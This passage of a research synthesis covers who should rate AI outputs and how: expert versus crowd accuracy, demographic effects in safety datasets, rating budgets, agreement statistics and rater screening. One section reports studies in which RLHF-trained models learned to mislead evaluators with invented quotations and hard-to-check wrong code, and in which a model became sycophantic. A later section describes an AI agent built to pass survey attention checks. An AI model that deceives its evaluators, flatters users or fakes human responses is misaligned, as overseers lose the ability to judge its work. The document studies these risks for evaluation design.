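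A reply can also be partly right. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots helped people with medical decisions no more than an ordinary internet search did, partly because the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations. A single "safe" or "unsafe" rating does not suit such a reply, but an operator can split the reply into claims and send the medical ones to a specialist.

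Having more than one specialist check answers is advisable. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level compared physicians' answers with a chatbot's in 70 cases. Evaluators at every level preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. But they found factual errors in 46%, 33% and 56% of the chatbot's answers, and their agreement on which answers contained errors was too low to count as reliable. Agreement on which answer is better is therefore weak evidence that the same people can find a dangerous mistake.

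All of this evidence is medical. Lay crowds probably have the same weakness when judging chemical and legal advice, because people who don't know a subject can't easily tell a fluent wrong answer from a fluent right one.

### Answers trained to win approval

Crowds find a model's outputs harder to judge once developers have trained it on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this training on two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs.

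Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct, so they could count how often people approved wrong ones.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
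|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers designed the programming reward to imitate how their evaluators checked code, rather than taking it directly from people. In all three cases, the evaluators approved more outputs after the training, but the models' accuracy barely changed. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so carelessness does not explain the result.

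The trained reading model got better at defending wrong answers. It invented quotations and statistics, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could still pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the approval signal was the cause.

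The evaluators worked alone and under time pressure, so the study did not measure a crowd's judgment. For the reading answers, however, training raised the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers from below half to above half. Above half, Condorcet's theorem implies that larger groups are more likely to approve a wrong answer by majority vote. If evaluators erred independently and every question were equally hard, a majority of 11 would approve a wrong answer 27% of the time at the first row's "before" rate and 85% of the time at its "after" rate.

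Those models were tiny by current standards, and the later evidence is less controlled. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model flattered users too much. It also cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis, in which human evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Flattering users is different from defending a wrong answer, but a model can learn to do either from people's approval. Debate may be one remedy, since it helped the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Operators who train models on ratings should retest their raters on items with known answers after each round of training, because raters who judged the old model accurately may not judge the new one as well.

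### Facts outside the text

A professional programmer who reads only an agent's claim that "all tests passed" can't check it any better than a lay user. Expertise helps only if the expert can examine the files, the commands and the results.

Access alone may not be enough. In the closest evidence, from Wen and colleagues, programmers could run the code but still approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs, having checked only a few cases each. Where possible, an operator should use software to compare the agent's claims with a record the agent cannot edit, and have a specialist examine what the software cannot verify. Users can still help, because they know what they asked for and can report, for example, that the agent deleted a folder it should have left alone.

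### How far experts can serve as the standard

Most of these comparisons treat the expert label as the truth, but experts often disagree. The three fact-checkers in Allen's experiment all chose the same category for only 49.3% of the articles. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.

Physicians are no more unanimous. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two per case, decided whether an AI answer met a medical criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The overall pass rate was 77%, and two physicians passing cases at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict.

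The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient doctors would hardly have helped. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving raters the patient's age and medication may therefore help, although such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

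In one mental health study, three psychiatrists disagreed most about the AI replies where mistakes could do the most harm, those that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had them rate 360 replies on eight criteria after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies, ran from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The measure can exaggerate disagreement when the replies are similar in quality, and on average these ratings deviated by only about half a point on a five-point scale.

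The lowest figure was for whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. When one psychiatrist gave a reply 4 points, another gave it 2 points in 96% of cases. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues think this is a disagreement about values that averaging would only hide. An operator could still ask raters whether a reply contains an explicit reminder, which is a factual question almost any rater can answer, and then decide openly whether to require one.

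Experts can also agree and be wrong. Five people trained on the same policy can share its blind spots, so their errors are correlated. In the image study, some groups of raters gave higher harm scores to many images that all five experts had called safe. People who belong to a stereotyped group may recognise an insult that the policy's writers had never met. A general crowd can still miss it, because everyone else can outvote them. Allen and colleagues likewise worry that a majority could certify falsehoods over a minority's objections.

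The table shows which raters this evidence supports for each kind of question. The entries for slurs, threats, and chemical and legal advice are extrapolations, because none of the comparisons above tested those topics separately.

| What the question requires | Who should judge | How to divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing visible content (gore, slurs) | Crowd | Policy specialists write the rule and decide borderline cases |
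| Understanding social meaning (stereotypes, threats) | Both | Include people from the group affected, show them the context and report their ratings separately |
| Checking public facts (misinformation) | Both | A politically balanced crowd sorts older claims; fact-checkers take breaking news and close calls |
| Specialist knowledge (medical, chemical or legal harm) | Expert | At least two specialists judge accuracy and danger; lay raters judge whether the advice is clear |
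| Facts outside the text (what an agent did) | Expert, with access to the records | Software checks the logs first; users report whether the agent did what they asked |

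## Choosing who rates, and what demographic differences mean

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item and publish little about them, so nobody can tell whether different raters would have produced a different label. To find out, researchers need many ratings of the same item from people whose backgrounds they know.

### The DICES dataset

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the first part, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. They had aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, but 49 of the 104 belonged to the youngest group, Generation Z. The second part has 990 conversations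 and 173 raters in the United States and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". About 33% of the verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60% "safe" and 6% "unsure".

Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Because the experts also write the company's rating guidelines, the labels alone don't show whether lay raters missed real dangers or Google's policy was stricter than the public.

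In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured agreement within and between groups in the same data. On their scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. The ratio of a group's internal agreement to its agreement with everyone else is above 1 if members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

| Group (number of raters) | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
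|---|---|---|---|
| White men (9) | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latino women (12) | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latino raters (22) | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women (16) | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women (16) | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women (9) | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Agreement is low even within the most cohesive groups. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". White women and Asian women each agreed more with people outside their group than with each other, so neither group has a shared outlook on safety.

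To check for chance results, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and counted how often a random group looked as unusual as the real one. Testing this many groups will produce some significant results by chance. After a standard correction for this, only the ratio for the nine White men was still significant.

### How recruitment can flip a label

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the 350 conversations, in which a person writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Black raters called it unsafe more often (70% of 23) than White raters did (36% of 25). Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence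 have made Black Americans more sensitive to the reference.

Suppose an operator recruits only from these two groups. A pool that is four-fifths White and one-fifth Black gives

0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 70% = 43% unsafe

and an evenly divided pool gives

0.5 × 36% + 0.5 × 70% = 53% unsafe.

"Unsafe" now has a majority, although nobody has changed their opinion and the question and aggregation rule are the same. If the operator draws the usual five raters at random from the pool, the chance of at least three "unsafe" votes rises from 37% to 55%.

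These percentages come from very few people. The gap between the groups is about 34 points, and its standard error is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 25 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 23) ≈ 0.135,

or between 13 and 14 points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 7 points to about 60. Even that is probably too generous, because Homan and colleagues picked this conversation out of 350 as an illustration, and striking examples tend to look less striking when somebody repeats the measurement.

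The 43% has a standard error of about eight points and the 53% about seven, so either pool's true figure could be above or below half. The difference between the pools is estimated more precisely. It is always three-tenths of the gap between the groups, or ten points here, with a standard error of four. An operator can conclude that recruitment probably matters for this item, but can't be sure that an even pool would call it unsafe.

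### Separating group effects from individual ones

Collecting more conversations doesn't remove this uncertainty. If a group of ten raters happens to include two very strict people, the group will look strict on every conversation it rates. An ordinary regression treats the group's thousands of ratings as independent, even though they come from only ten people.

A multilevel model avoids the mistake by giving each rater and each conversation a term of its own:

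rating = overall level + group effects + this rater's strictness + this conversation's severity + random error

The model estimates from the data how much strictness varies between people of the same background. It then counts a group difference only to the extent that it exceeds what a few unusual individuals could produce. Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian versions of such models to both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and 101,286 rater-conversation pairs. These versions give the probability that an effect exists and that it is large enough to matter.

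Neither ethnicity nor gender alone had a clear effect on the ratings once the model accounted for the other attributes, but combinations of the two did. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more safety problems than men, while among East Asian raters, women reported fewer. Comparing all women with all men hides this because the opposite differences partly cancel. A pool balanced separately by gender and ethnicity can still have an uneven mix of the two, for example if most of its Asian raters are men.

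In the model, severity also had a stronger effect on Indigenous raters' answers. Their estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts had rated benign to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 points. But there were just ten Indigenous raters, from very different peoples. One estimate compares those with less education to White raters, and its interval runs from slightly less likely to call a conversation unsafe to nearly 16 times as likely. Adding the combinations to the model barely improved its predictions overall.

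The paper should not be cited on age, because its findings on age are contradictory. The results section reports fewer "safe" ratings from older people, but the discussion describes younger raters as more likely to answer "unsafe".

### Images and other countries

For the DIVE dataset, described in *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters evenly from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, as in their 2024 image study. Each rater scored about 50 of 1,000 images from the Adversarial Nibbler contest.

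The average differences were small. When raters scored harm to themselves, a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 57% for Black raters compared with White raters, and 50.3% for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. The gaps between women and men and between Black and White raters narrowed when people judged harm to others. Raters may therefore know that an image would hurt somebody else even when it doesn't hurt them, so an operator should specify which harm it is asking about.

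Small average differences between groups can hide large disagreements over particular images. The researchers simulated ordinary labelling by drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, 100 times. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the remaining raters passed. Repeating the draw adds limited reassurance because each of the five ethnic groups supplied only about six ratings per image, so the draws mostly reused the same people's ratings. The researchers had also chosen images on which earlier raters disagreed, so the share of images with such splits would be lower in an ordinary collection.

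The raters in these two datasets all lived in the United States or Britain, except for the Indian raters in the second part of DICES. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 papers for safety datasets that record both the demographics and the countries of their raters, and found eight. They sorted the countries into four quadrants using two dimensions from the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression values.

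On roughly 10% of items, a majority of raters in exactly one quadrant would probably have called the item unsafe. One such item was a comment sneering at the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it harmful, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The 10% figure falls to about 3% if "probably" means a probability of 70% instead of 50%. A quadrant could also qualify with as few as three raters.

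Saakyan and colleagues say a less diverse pool would wrongly label these items safe. That assumes one quadrant's objection is enough to make an item unsafe. Under a simple majority of quadrants, the other three would outvote the objecting quadrant even if the operator had recruited it. Recruiting a group therefore achieves little unless the operator also reports its ratings separately or uses a rule that gives them weight.

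### How much a rater's background explains

Age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for only about 5% of the differences in strictness between raters in the eight datasets, and cultural region accounted for about as much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single attribute explained more than 1.7% of the variation between ratings of the same item in DICES, or more than 6.2% in any of the three datasets they studied. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

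These numbers seem to make careful recruitment pointless, but a small share of individual variation can go with a large difference between groups. Take two groups of equal size that together split 50–50, and let the share answering "unsafe" differ between them by d. Each group's average then lies d/2 from the middle, so the variance between groups is (d/2)². The total variance of the yes-or-no votes is 1/4. Dividing one by the other gives

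share of variation explained = d².

A figure of 1.7% therefore corresponds to a gap of about 13 points, which is enough to reverse the majority on a close item. Even the 34-point gap over the lynching tree explains only about 11% of the variation in those votes, and the rest is disagreement among people of the same ethnicity.

Wang and colleagues make the same reply, arguing that averaging over more raters shrinks the effect of individual quirks but not of differences shared by a group. They asked AI models to predict ratings with and without the raters' demographics. Including demographics hardly improved predictions for single raters (balanced accuracy went from 58.7% to 58.8%), but it cut the squared error in predicting the whole pool's average from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of that gain must have another cause, because demographics also improved the models' direct estimates of general opinion,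 which shouldn't depend on who a particular rater is.

Ethnicity or age is therefore a poor guide to how one person will vote. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, warns against inferring an individual's behaviour from the group's. The same caution applies to new multi-country test sets. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) used two native speakers per country for each item, and *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) used three local bilingual raters for each reply. Local raters can supply knowledge that outsiders lack, such as whether an act is illegal where they live. But two or three raters are too few to distinguish differences between countries from differences between individuals.

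### Bias to correct, or knowledge and values to keep

Researchers disagree about what to do with the differences they find between groups of raters. Some treat them as a defect in the labels. Halevy and colleagues, whom Aroyo and colleagues cite, traced bias against African American English from raters' labels into hate speech detection software. A rater who mistakes friendly dialect for abuse has misread the words, even if many other raters do the same. Other research has linked raters' attitudes towards racism to how they label racist posts.

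Keeping every difference between groups is also difficult when their views conflict. In Saakyan's data, 11 of 15 raters from one quadrant found a post congratulating Uganda on fighting homosexuality harmful, but only one of five from another did. If a view deserves respect because a group holds it, so does the second group's tolerance of the post, and an AI company with one product for both groups has to overrule one of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues also concede that their index can't separate good disagreement from bad. A group of badly trained raters could look as cohesive as a group with a distinctive experience of the world.

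The opposing argument is that "bias" implies a correct value to deviate from, and the White raters' 36% is no more neutral than the Black raters' 70%. Taking the pool's majority as the standard makes whichever group is smaller look biased. The smaller group may also know more. Someone whose family remembers lynchings may recognise a threat where others see a strange remark about a tree. Even when every rater knows the relevant facts, the people a remark is aimed at still have a good claim to be heard on whether it harms them. For these reasons, Aroyo and colleagues deliberately write of "diversity" instead of "bias". They argue that a model tested only on averaged opinions may fail the people whose opinions the average removed.

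Each position fits only some items, and an operator can often find out which one fits a given item by giving raters the missing information and asking again. For example, the operator could tell raters what a lynching tree was, or what a phrase means in the writer's dialect. If the groups then agree, they had differed in knowledge, and the informed answers should replace the earlier ones. If they still disagree, the difference is probably one of values, which the operator has to settle openly. DICES and DIVE did not include a second round of this kind, so their group differences remain a mixture of knowledge and values.

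Even sincere values may not all deserve equal weight. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) name two doubtful cases: preferences that work against the rater's interests because the rater lacks information, and preferences that can only be satisfied at other people's expense.

### Four ways to recruit

| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
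| Match the census | Estimating what a population thinks | Too few raters from small groups |
| Recruit equal-sized groups | Comparing groups | The raw average describes no real population |
| Oversample the people affected | Finding harms that others miss | The operator has to decide who is affected |
| Accept volunteers | Collecting many ratings cheaply | Nobody knows whom they represent |

If a group makes up 5% of the population, a census-matched pool of 100 raters contains about five of its members, and the standard error of the share of them who rate an output "unsafe" can be as high as 22 percentage points. With 20 members, it would be at most 11 points.

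PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and include census-matched samples from Britain and the United States. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues used the scores to simulate different samples of people choosing one model for everybody. Small samples more often chose a model that the population liked less, and samples of 100 American men chose worse for the American sample as a whole than 100 representative people did. A sample of 100 White Americans chose slightly better than a representative one for the population on average, but worse for people who weren't White. An operator who checked only the average would have missed that harm. The scores measured how much people liked the replies, not how safe they were, but the same could happen with safety ratings.

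Equal-sized groups give every group a usable number, and reweighting turns those numbers into a population estimate. The operator multiplies each group's result by its share of the population and adds them up. The pool calculation for the lynching tree did exactly this: an even pool gives a raw figure of 53%, which becomes 43% when the population is four-fifths White. Reweighting costs some precision, because a few people's ratings count for more than others'. If individual ratings vary about equally in every group,

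effective number of raters = n / Σ (W² / s),

where W is a group's share of the population and s its share of the pool. For 100 raters split evenly and reweighted to 80–20, this is 100 / (0.64/0.5 + 0.04/0.5), or about 74.

Oversampling makes the most sense when an item concerns an identifiable group. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that demographic effects seem strongest when the content matches the rater's identity, as with LGBTQ raters and homophobic posts. The operator should name the groups before seeing any ratings, since otherwise it could choose whichever group gives the answer it wants. Oversampling also means asking people to look at abuse aimed at them. DIVE's designers reduced this burden by hiding each image until the rater chose to view it.

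Ratings from volunteers are the hardest to interpret. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) criticise Chatbot Arena for relying on anonymous volunteers. They instead recruited 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States across 22 demographic groups and reweighted the results to match the census. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. A site with mostly young visitors would therefore publish a different ranking from one based on a representative sample, and couldn't correct it without knowing its visitors' ages.

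The authors work for Prolific, which sells access to paid participants and so gains from this criticism. Its participants also chose to sign up, and PRISM and DIVE both recruited through Prolific. Prolific records participants' backgrounds, which makes reweighting possible, but weights for age and ethnicity can't correct for an unrecorded trait, such as a liking for new technology.

Better sampling also can't make up for a badly chosen task. When Petrova and colleagues asked which of two models was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which model was the overall winner. Participants had chosen their own topics, and few of those conversations gave either model much opportunity to do something dangerous. To learn how different groups judge danger, an operator has to show them dangerous items and have enough people from each group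 rate the same ones.

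## How many ratings to collect and how to screen raters

An operator who can afford 1,000 ratings could have five people judge the same 200 items, which samples more of the AI system's outputs, or have 20 people judge the same 50, which samples more of the people who might object to them. The better split between the number of items (N) and the number of raters per item (K) depends on whether ratings vary more between items or between raters.

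### More items or more raters

Suppose the operator wants to estimate how often people consider a chatbot's replies unsafe. If the same K raters judge all N items, the average rating has

variance = item variance / N + rater variance / K + residual variance / (N × K)

Item variance measures how much the replies differ in how unsafe people find them, and rater variance measures how much people differ in strictness. Residual variance covers everything else, such as slips and one person's reaction to one reply. As an illustration, these variances could be 0.10, 0.03 and 0.12, which add up to 0.25, the variance of yes-or-no votes that split evenly. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the three terms.

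| Items × raters | Item term | Rater term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0300 | 0.00012 | 0.174 |
| 200 × 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0060 | 0.00012 | 0.081 |
| 50 × 20 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0.00012 | 0.060 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0003 | 0.00012 | 0.102 |

With five raters, nearly all the error comes from which raters were chosen, and rating more items wouldn't reduce that error. For a budget of B ratings, the best number of raters, K, is √(B × rater variance / item variance), which is about 17 here.

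The raters don't all have to judge every item, though. If 100 people judge ten items each, 200 items still get five ratings apiece, but the rater term falls to 0.03/100 and the standard error to about 0.030. Many people working short sessions therefore estimate the overall rate more precisely than a few people working long ones, although each new recruit has to be trained and screened.

That plan is less useful for labelling individual items. The estimated share of people who would call a given reply unsafe has a standard error of about 17 percentage points with five ratings and about nine with 20. Comparing two chatbots is easier than rating one if the same people judge both, because a strict rater marks both down and most of the strictness cancels out.

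The formula comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* analyses one set of test scores in which the rater variance was only 0.003, while the variance from people doing better on some tasks than on others was 0.493, so adding raters would have helped very little. An operator can find out whether more raters would help by having about 20 people rate the same 30 items in a pilot and fitting a multilevel model to the results.

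### What simulations add

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied the related problem of how many ratings it takes to show that one AI model matches people's judgements better than another. They fitted a simulator to real ratings of offensive or toxic posts and used it to generate human ratings, ratings from a model A that answers exactly as people do, and ratings from a model B with some added error. Even with 1,000 items, a test comparing average ratings needed at least 25 raters per item to detect A's advantage.

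The number of ratings needed depends heavily on what the operator compares. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran a similar simulation with categories instead of scores. For the DICES safety conversations, comparing majority labels took 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rater per item. Comparing the full split of opinion took 500 ratings, with 80 raters per item. But 500 ratings at 80 per item cover about six conversations, which are far too few to include most of the ways a chatbot can fail, even if the result is statistically significant.

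Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend collecting more items to study the majority vote and more raters, often over ten per item, to study the range of opinion. Both simulations treated ratings on different items as unrelated, as if no one had rated more than one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. They repeatedly sampled real ratings, keeping track of who gave each one, and compared the results with samples that ignored who the raters were. The table gives the smallest budget that revealed A's advantage when they replaced 30% of B's answers at random.

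| Dataset and comparison | Ratings needed, ignoring who rated | Ratings needed, tracking raters |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, split of opinion | 1,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
| DICES, majority label | 5,000 (40 per item) | 5,000 (40 per item) |
| Toxic comments, split of opinion | 500 (9 per item) | 1,000 (20 per item) |
| Toxic comments, majority label | 500 (1 per item) | 2,500 (1 per item) |

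Tracking who gave each rating never made the task easier. When the researchers replaced only 20% of B's answers, 25,000 DICES ratings were enough to compare majority labels if they ignored who had rated, but 50,000 were too few if they tracked raters. The rule about majority votes also didn't hold on DICES, where 40 raters per item worked better than one.

These numbers are rough. The researchers tried only nine budget sizes, so the true increase from 500 to 2,500 could be much smaller. Each toxic comment had only five real raters, so "20 per item" means reusing the same five people's answers. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also provides some evidence against repeated ratings. It found that rating a set of documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But that study had only three ratings per document,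 so it is weak evidence about collecting 20.

### Measuring agreement

Once the ratings are in, most operators check how far the raters agree. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement, as in the comparison of DICES groups. Suppose two raters judge ten replies. Both say "safe" on eight, both say "unsafe" on one, and they disagree on one, so the observed disagreement is 0.1. Their 20 labels include 17 "safe" and 3 "unsafe". Two of these labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 17 × 3 / (20 × 19), or 0.268, so alpha is 1 − 0.1/0.268 = 0.63.

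If the raters had instead agreed on five unsafe replies and four safe ones, alpha would be 0.81. If they had agreed on nine safe replies and split on the tenth, it would be 0. They agree 90% of the time in all three cases, but in the last one they never agree that a reply is unsafe, so there is no evidence that they can recognise unsafe replies. *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety test set, found the same effect when it compared an AI model's labels with people's. Agreement on whether a reply was relevant was high, but Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic for two raters, was only 0.63 because nearly all the replies were relevant.

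Low alpha has at least three possible causes, and each calls for a different response. If the instructions are unclear, rewriting them should raise agreement, as it did when Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) clarified a vague set of rules for classifying political texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Careless raters will also disagree with their own earlier answers. Raters with different values will repeat their answers consistently and keep disagreeing with each other after the rules are clear. High alpha doesn't prove accuracy, since raters who all believe that mixing vinegar and bleach is harmless will agree perfectly.

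A single alpha can also hide the items on which raters are split. If ten raters judge 100 replies, unanimously calling 40 safe and 40 unsafe but splitting five to five on the other 20, alpha is 0.78. It would be about the same if the raters agreed about every reply but each mislabeled a random 6% by mistake. More raters would correct those mistakes but wouldn't resolve the 20 even splits.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found such variation in ratings of software work. In one dataset, three raters per item judged how well short summaries described computer code, and the overall alpha was 0.75. All three gave the same score to 51% of the Java summaries but only 32% of the Python ones. In another dataset, six people rated programmers' notes about their changes, and on nearly half of the notes their scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.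 Alpha is bound to be low among items chosen for disagreement, so the share of such items is more informative than their alpha. An operator should publish that share or, better, how raters split on each item.

### Screening out careless raters

Operators commonly use four checks to screen raters. A minimum time catches people who answer before they could have read the item. Operators should set it from a pilot and adjust it for the item's length, since a fixed limit penalises fast readers on short replies. An attention check is an instruction hidden in the task, such as "choose 'unsure' for this one", which shows whether the rater read that line. Repeated items test whether a rater gives the same answer later in the session, and known-answer items test whether the rater gets clear cases right.

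Known-answer items need the most care. They should include both safe and unsafe replies, because a rater who always presses "safe" will pass a test made only of safe ones. They should also have answers that facts can settle. An operator who uses the joke about religion as a test item will remove raters for their opinions. The bleach reply is a fair test of chemical knowledge, but failing it doesn't show that a rater was careless.

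Some operators also drop raters who often disagree with the majority. This can remove honest minorities before it removes careless people. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters share one outlook and 20 share another, and that the two groups' honest answers differ on 30% of the items. Everyone slips 5% of the time. A member of the larger group then matches the majority on 95% of items, and a member of the smaller group on

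0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68%.

A careless member of the larger group, who reads half the items and guesses on the rest, matches the majority on

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%.

Any cut-off that removes careless raters also removes typical members of the smaller group. Alpha then rises, and the operator may mistake the loss of their dissenting ratings for an improvement in quality.

Self-consistency separates these people much better. Honest raters from both groups repeat their own answer about 90% of the time, and the half-guesser about 60%. With 20 repeated items and a pass mark of 16, about 96% of honest raters pass and about 95% of half-guessers fail. The repeats should be far enough apart that people don't remember their answers. The operator still needs a few known-answer items to catch anyone who presses one button throughout.

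The operator should choose its screening checks before seeing the results and report how many raters it removed from each group. DICES, for example, reports how many raters were removed. Publishing the labels both with and without the removed raters lets readers see whether screening changed the outcome.

### Raters who use AI

Some raters now ask a chatbot for the answer. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed workers using AI. Most of the 44 had expected it, and 31 had taken precautions, usually a warning or attention checks. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each reported by 28 of the 44.

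The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed any AI use, not the share of workers who use AI. The survey also covered only written answers. Raters who click "safe" or "unsafe" leave no writing style to examine, and disabling copy-and-paste does little when the answer is one click. But a chatbot saves these raters less work than it saves people who write answers.

Software can also complete the whole task without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini model. It took on an invented person's age, education and income, remembered its earlier answers, and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of 20 standard attention checks. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such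 as quoting the US Constitution exactly. An agent like this would defeat time limits and attention checks, and its memory would probably let it answer repeated items consistently.

Westwood's experiment shows what such software can do, but not how often people use it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a field study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies appeared to come from software, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The flagged responses were poor and inconsistent, which suggests old-fashioned scripts more than modern chatbots.

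The recruitment platform Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool. The tool made no errors on 249 test surveys, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, answer that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account for months on a platform that tracks its members. They also point out that Westwood withheld his code. Both sides can be right, because a capable agent exists but few people were using one on well-run platforms when Prolific looked. Human fraud may be the larger problem for now. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English, filling in surveys for money.

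### Why one shared model is worse than many careless raters

Raters who consult the same model repeat its errors, unlike careless raters, whose errors are scattered. Suppose each of 100 raters has a 65% chance of being right on an item, and 30 of them start copying a model that gets it wrong. On average, about 45 of the other 70 answer correctly and 25 incorrectly. With the 30 copied answers added, the wrong label has 55 votes and the right one 45. Copying by just under a quarter of the pool would be enough to reverse the expected majority here. The copiers together provide little more information than one rater, according to the formula for correlated raters.

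If the model gets the item right, the copiers help. But their votes look like 30 separate confirmations even when the model is wrong. The copiers also raise alpha and pass the usual checks, so screening tends to favour them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns of this kind of data, which appears human but carries a model's systematic distortions.

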